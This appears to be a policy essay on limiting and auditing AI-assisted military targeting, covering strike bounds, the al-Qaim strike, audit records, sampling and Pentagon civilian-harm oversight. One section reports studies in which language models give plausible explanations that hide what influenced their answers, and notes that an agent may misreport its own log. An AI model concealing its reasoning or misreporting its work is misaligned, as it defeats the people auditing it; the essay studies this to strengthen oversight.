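Geographic bounds protect troops best when they define where an agent may attack instead of where it may not. A rule to stay two kilometres from every friendly unit does not protect an allied launcher that moved overnight and reported its new position late. If the agent may attack only inside an area that commanders have cleared of their own forces, a late report matters less, as long as the launcher stays outside that area. This limit does not protect a hostage inside the area. The equivalent for an agent in a computer network is a list of machines it may enter. Such a list would stop the agent from reaching an American hospital but not from disabling a supplier that the hospital needs.

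Time limits make an approval expire. Suppose someone new arrives at a target building once every two days on average. If an approval lasts 24 hours, the chance that someone arrives between the last check and the strike is up to 39 per cent. If it lasts one hour, the chance is at most 2 per cent. Malicious code can also be made to expire. Stuxnet's makers gave it an expiry date of June 2012, but it had spread widely by then.

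The problem in Minab was old evidence, which a short approval would not have fixed. A better rule would block a strike on any building unless someone had examined a recent image of it, perhaps one from the past 30 days. This would have stopped the Minab strike at least until someone looked at a new image. People and models can misread new images too, so the rule should also require a search for civilian uses of the building. Commanders would be unable to strike some targets on the first day of a war, mostly ones that could not move.

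No-strike lists protect only places someone has recorded, as Israel's list of suspected hostage locations showed. The equivalent in air defence is a feed of flight plans and transponder codes, which needs a working data link.

An abort link lets a person call off an attack that has already begun. Newer Tomahawk missiles can receive new orders in flight, and one fired from 400 kilometres away takes almost half an hour to arrive. An air-defence missile leaves much less time to abort, since it may be in flight for less than a minute. Even with a longer flight, an abort link helps only if someone learns something new during the flight, and nobody is known to have done so before the missiles reached Minab.

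Designers also have to decide what an agent does when an enemy jams its communications link. A drone hunting trucks should turn back, since it will probably get another chance to strike. An air-defence system that always held fire without a link would leave the people it protects exposed, so it might keep firing at fast ballistic missiles but stop firing at anything that could be an aircraft. A hacking agent should stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. WannaCry's kill switch did the opposite, stopping the worm only on machines that could reach a particular web address.

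These limits do little to prevent retaliation, because an enemy may be responding to a whole campaign, as Iran was, rather than to particular strikes. A government could still forbid an agent to propose targets in a nuclear-armed country or on its ships, which would remove some of the worst cases.

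## How a targeting decision can be audited

On the night of February 2, 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, in response to a drone attack that killed three American service members in Jordan. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. She added that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. Two years later, the military could not tell reporters whether AI had played any part in the strike that killed al-Rawi.

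### What the military could not say about al-Rawi's death

Reporters on a joint investigation by Airwars (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026) and The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) asked whether AI was the source of the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The spokesperson also said investigators had found no errors in how analysts vetted the target or estimated collateral casualties.

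Both answers can be true if nobody recorded what Maven contributed. An investigator would then find no sign of AI in the file, whether or not the algorithms had picked out the target. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

The spokesperson lacked at least two records: a list of the strikes in which Maven had proposed a target, and a trail from each target back to the images and reports behind it. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, concluded that the military doesn't keep such records. But they may exist in Maven's logs, where the people answering the question could not see them or did not look.

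A complete record might have shown that the software was not at fault. Days after the strike, al-Rawi's family told CNN that American bombs had hit three houses about 500 metres away where a militia stored weapons. Tawfeeq's *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed* reports that rockets from the burning store flew in all directions for four hours and that one hit a car beside al-Rawi. Airwars later reported that the American strike itself hit the car. If the family's first account is right, Maven may have helped find a real weapons store. An auditor would then want to know whether the casualty estimate had allowed for rockets flying into a compound of about 440 houses.

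The official counts of the dead are also hard to reconcile. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), from the US-led coalition against Islamic State, reports two civilian deaths that night for al-Qaim and a Syrian site combined. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists one man killed in al-Qaim and does not mention a second death. For a strike in December 2023, the coalition reported one death and two injuries, while the annual report lists two deaths and one injury. New evidence may explain the changes, but neither document gives a reason.

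The unit involved in the al-Qaim strike interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. Airwars found the family online. The family had received a two-line condolence letter from an Air Force general, with no mention of how al-Rawi died.

### What the record should hold

An auditor should be able to reconstruct a decision without relying on the memory of the people who made it. That requires a record of every step, including steps that software carried out alone.

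| Step | What to record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Every source, the date of the underlying image or report, and searches that found nothing | Whether the evidence was current and what the file left out |
| AI analysis | Model version, settings, instructions, full output and confidence score | Whether the same inputs give the same result |
| Choice of weapon | Casualty estimate, the population data behind it, and rejected alternatives, including not striking | Whether a safer option was available |
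| Search for own citizens and friendly forces | Where staff looked, when, and whether they found nobody or had no information | Whether anyone mistook missing data for an empty building |
| Review | Names of reviewers, what each one opened, time spent and any objections | Whether people examined the evidence or only the summary |
| Legal advice | The facts the lawyer saw, the question and the answer | Whether the advice rested on a wrong label |
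| Approval and strike | Who approved it, when, for how long, and any later changes | Whether the crew attacked the target the commander approved |
| Assessment | Damage, reports of harm and corrections to databases | Whether the same error could happen again |

Dates are the simplest item on this list and among the most useful. The record needs the date the picture was taken or the date a person last confirmed what the building was. The database entry date is not enough, because someone can copy a ten-year-old description into a new file today.

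Auditors need to check a model's confidence scores against results. If a model gives a score of 0.9 to 200 targets, about 180 of them should be correct. If only 140 are, the score is too high, and officers who rely on it will approve targets that are less likely to be correct than they think.

The record also has to show which statements came from AI, even after somebody copies them into another document. In the case of the Chinese ship, that information disappeared when the analyst turned the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. Labeling AI-generated statements is feasible. In 2025, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Project Maven, said his agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence, according to Airwars. If staff had attached such a label in 2024 and carried it into the target file, Central Command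 could have answered the reporters' question.

Separate software that the AI agent can't change should record each of the agent's database queries and the reply, because an agent that keeps its own log may summarise its work incorrectly or leave out a failed search. Assuming 100 megabytes per decision, the records for 13,000 targets would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Full-length drone video would need much more space, but auditors mainly need the parts that reviewers saw.

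### Why a model's stated reasons may be wrong

An agent could add an explanation to the record, for example that it classified a truck as a launcher because of a long object under the tarpaulin. But a language model produces that explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it may not describe the calculation that led to the classification.

A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude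 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but an auditor shouldn't assume that without a test.

People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered. Auditors therefore need to check an officer's written reason for approving a strike too.

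An auditor can rerun a model's decision with one input changed, which isn't possible with an officer's decision. Suppose an agent recommended striking a building that was listed as a barracks in an old database entry, and explained that the building had the typical shape of a barracks. The auditor could run the saved model 50 times with the entry and 50 times without it. If the model recommended the strike in 46 runs with the entry and only 9 without it, the entry had a large influence on the recommendation, even though the agent gave the building's shape as its reason.

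This test requires the exact model version and everything the databases returned at the time. An agent that searched today's databases might find a correction made after the strike. Even with perfect records, the test shows which inputs mattered but not how the network combined them. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who testified in September, warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation, according to Military Times. If engineers can't explain or reproduce a system's recommendations, commanders have good reason to give it less influence over targets.

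### Who can inspect a decision

Commanders can see everything and question everyone involved. But they are investigating their own orders or their colleagues', and the Pentagon can withhold the findings, as it has with the Minab investigation. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 can't replace such an investigation, because it happens before troops receive a weapon and can't show how they later use it.

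Each combatant command must also have a civilian-harm assessment cell. Its staff compare reports of harm with known operations, collect video and intelligence, and decide whether American forces more likely than not caused the harm. They cannot always match a report to an operation. According to the Department of Defense, Africa Command closed five reports in 2024 without accepting responsibility, and it could not connect four of them with any strike. Under department policy, assessments should document the causes of civilian harm. These would include a wrong output from an AI system, so staff already have a reason to look for one.

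Outside investigators can't see target files, but they can interview families, buy satellite images and search social media, and they often supply the first evidence. In the last four months of 2024, the coalition acknowledged probable civilian harm by its own or US forces in three cases, two of which came from Airwars. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments.

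Congress can demand secret documents and withhold money, though the majority party controls most subpoenas and the Pentagon can delay its answers. The law already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties each year, but not to state whether AI was involved. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information. The Pentagon put the cost of preparing its report on 2024 at about $2,450, so the addition would be cheap if the commands had kept the necessary records.

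Courts are better at making the government release documents than at judging a strike. The New York Times sued for the military's civilian-harm assessments and obtained more than 1,000 of them. But in 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The judges held that the choice of target was a political question that courts could not decide. The government can also withhold evidence by claiming it is a state secret.

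The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, is probably best placed to audit many targeting decisions. The office has staff with security clearances and is outside the chain of command that approves strikes. Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), the notice that opened a review of targeting in Latin America and the Caribbean, cites the office's legal right of access to the people and materials it considers necessary. The notice does not mention AI, but a review of this kind could examine what software contributed to each target.

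The Department of Defense inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them, and the public may not see the findings. The full text of the office's February 2026 *Management Advisory* on targeting terminology is classified, and the public summary gives little beyond the title and the number of recommendations. Just Security also reports doubts about the office's political independence after the previous inspector general was dismissed.

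### The inspector general's review and the staff cuts

In May 2026, the Department of Defense OIG (2026) published a review of the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The Pentagon adopted the plan in August 2022, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, and meant to finish it by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commands with analysis and training, and began work on a shared database of civilian harm.

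The review lists seven objectives as mostly complete by February 2025 in its main text, but six in its appendix. None was fully complete by the deadline. In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed closing the centre or cutting it heavily. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department had already stopped work on the plan. The Army stopped funding the database, the centre lost many of its staff and leaders, and the senior committee in charge of the plan stopped meeting.

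Some problems predated the proposed cuts. The committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for each action. The database was officially on schedule for October 2025, but users who tested it had found it unusable.

Hegseth's cuts reduced staff across a number of civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to unnamed sources in the investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried. This is consistent with Lawfare's figure of about 166 people hired for the policy, a tenth of which is about 17. Military officials told the inspector general's staff that the cuts also put American personnel at greater risk, partly because commands would know less about the area where they were fighting.

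Two of the review's less noticed findings matter for auditing AI. The Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on operations, had not standardised how confident intelligence staff must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified, so "high confidence" could mean different things at two headquarters. It also had not set minimum standards for civilian-harm assessments, such as a list of questions every assessment must answer. If assessments had been required to state which software helped choose the target, someone would have had to look for that information after al-Rawi's death.

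Policy officials refused to let the inspector general's staff observe a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. If officials can keep inspectors out of a planning meeting, the inspector general's legal right to see a target file may also be weaker in practice.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and follow a policy on civilian casualties. The review concluded that the department "may not comply" with that policy and recommended a plan to ensure that it does. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a plan. He replied that the centre still had full-time staff and that the department would finish reviewing its policy by the end of 2026. His answer is insufficient because the law also assigns the centre specific tasks, and the database was meant to support three of the centre's nine legal purposes.

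Critics went further than the inspector general. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that the Army was breaking the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar charge in a July letter quoted by The Intercept (2026). In May, The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's former chief of harm assessments had called the review a "whitewash". Around the time the review was released, the commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The cancelled database could have helped corroborate such reports.

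### How many decisions an auditor must check

Nobody could examine every decision in a campaign against 13,000 targets in depth, but a random sample can reveal a good deal. Here, a decision is wrong if the available evidence did not support attacking the target, even if the building turned out to be empty. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the sample must satisfy

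n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1 per cent of targeting decisions contain an error, auditors need to review 299 randomly chosen decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that they recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only half, they need to review about twice as many decisions.

| True error rate | Sample needed if auditors recognise every error | Sample needed if they recognise half |
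|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If auditors find no errors in about 3,000 decisions, the 3/n rule used earlier for air-defence software puts the error rate below 0.1 per cent, provided they would have recognised any error. That could still mean up to 13 wrong targets in a campaign against 13,000. Finding no errors in a sample of 299 would only put the rate below 1 per cent, which could mean up to 130 wrong targets in the same campaign.

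A sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If auditors found three errors in 299 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The errors themselves may be more useful than the estimate, because auditors can trace each one to its cause, then use the records of sources and versions to search for other decisions that relied on the same database entry or model version.

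Auditors have to choose decisions at random. If they look only at strikes that led to complaints, they will miss mistakes that killed nobody or that no witness could report to a journalist. If commanders pick the files, they may pick the tidiest ones. Auditors should also take some decisions from every unit and model version. If one faulty update affected 40 targets out of 13,000, a simple random sample of 299 would have only about a 60 per cent chance of including any of them.

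Auditors need evidence that the original reviewers did not use, such as a new image, another agency's records or a call to someone who knows the place. Without it, they could approve a file like Minab's a second time. They should also examine targets that commanders rejected, because a system that wrongly rules out enemy launchers as targets can get a country's own soldiers killed.

If reviewing each decision takes four hours, which is also an assumption, 299 decisions would take about 1,200 hours, or roughly six weeks for five people. A sample of 3,000 would take 20 people 15 weeks, and fewer than 20 people remained on the civilian-harm teams after the cuts. That is a small effort compared with the cost of the campaign. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment has called for reviews of this kind, and asked at the September hearing to what extent the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its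 thousands of strikes.

### Objections from secrecy and speed

Detailed records could help an enemy by showing which radio intercepts the military relies on, what its satellites can see and perhaps how to disguise a launcher so that a model misses it. A central archive would also attract spies, and even secret agencies can lose their most valuable files, as the NSA did with its hacking tool EternalBlue.

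These are good reasons not to publish the full records, but the inspector general's staff and the congressional committees already handle secret material. The military could keep the archive offline and divide it among several sites. The public could still learn how many decisions auditors checked, how many were wrong and whether AI was involved in a strike that killed civilians, since none of this would reveal where a satellite was looking.

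The military could also prove that nobody had altered a record, without revealing its contents. Software can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file. If the Pentagon gave Congress the hash of each day's records, auditors could later confirm that they were reading the same files. A hash can't show that the original entries were truthful, so auditors would still have to compare them with independent evidence.

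The objection that auditing takes too much time is weaker for most strikes, because software can record sources, versions and reviewing times automatically, and the audit happens later. Only the entries that people write take time before a strike. At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for 1,000 approvals would take about five and a half hours in total, shared among all the reviewers. If an officer doesn't have 20 seconds to explain an approval, they probably haven't had time to review the target either.

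In air defence, a Patriot crew with a minute to react has no time to write anything, so the equipment has to record what the radar detected, what the screen displayed and what the crew did, as an airliner's flight recorder does. Investigators could then reconstruct the sequence, and the recording would not delay the shot.

Officers who know the system is timing them may also hesitate when they need to act, or leave a file open to make their review look longer. The US military deals with a similar problem after aircraft accidents by conducting a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, separately from any inquiry that could lead to punishment. Routine audits of targeting could follow the same model, with a separate investigation where there is evidence of a crime.
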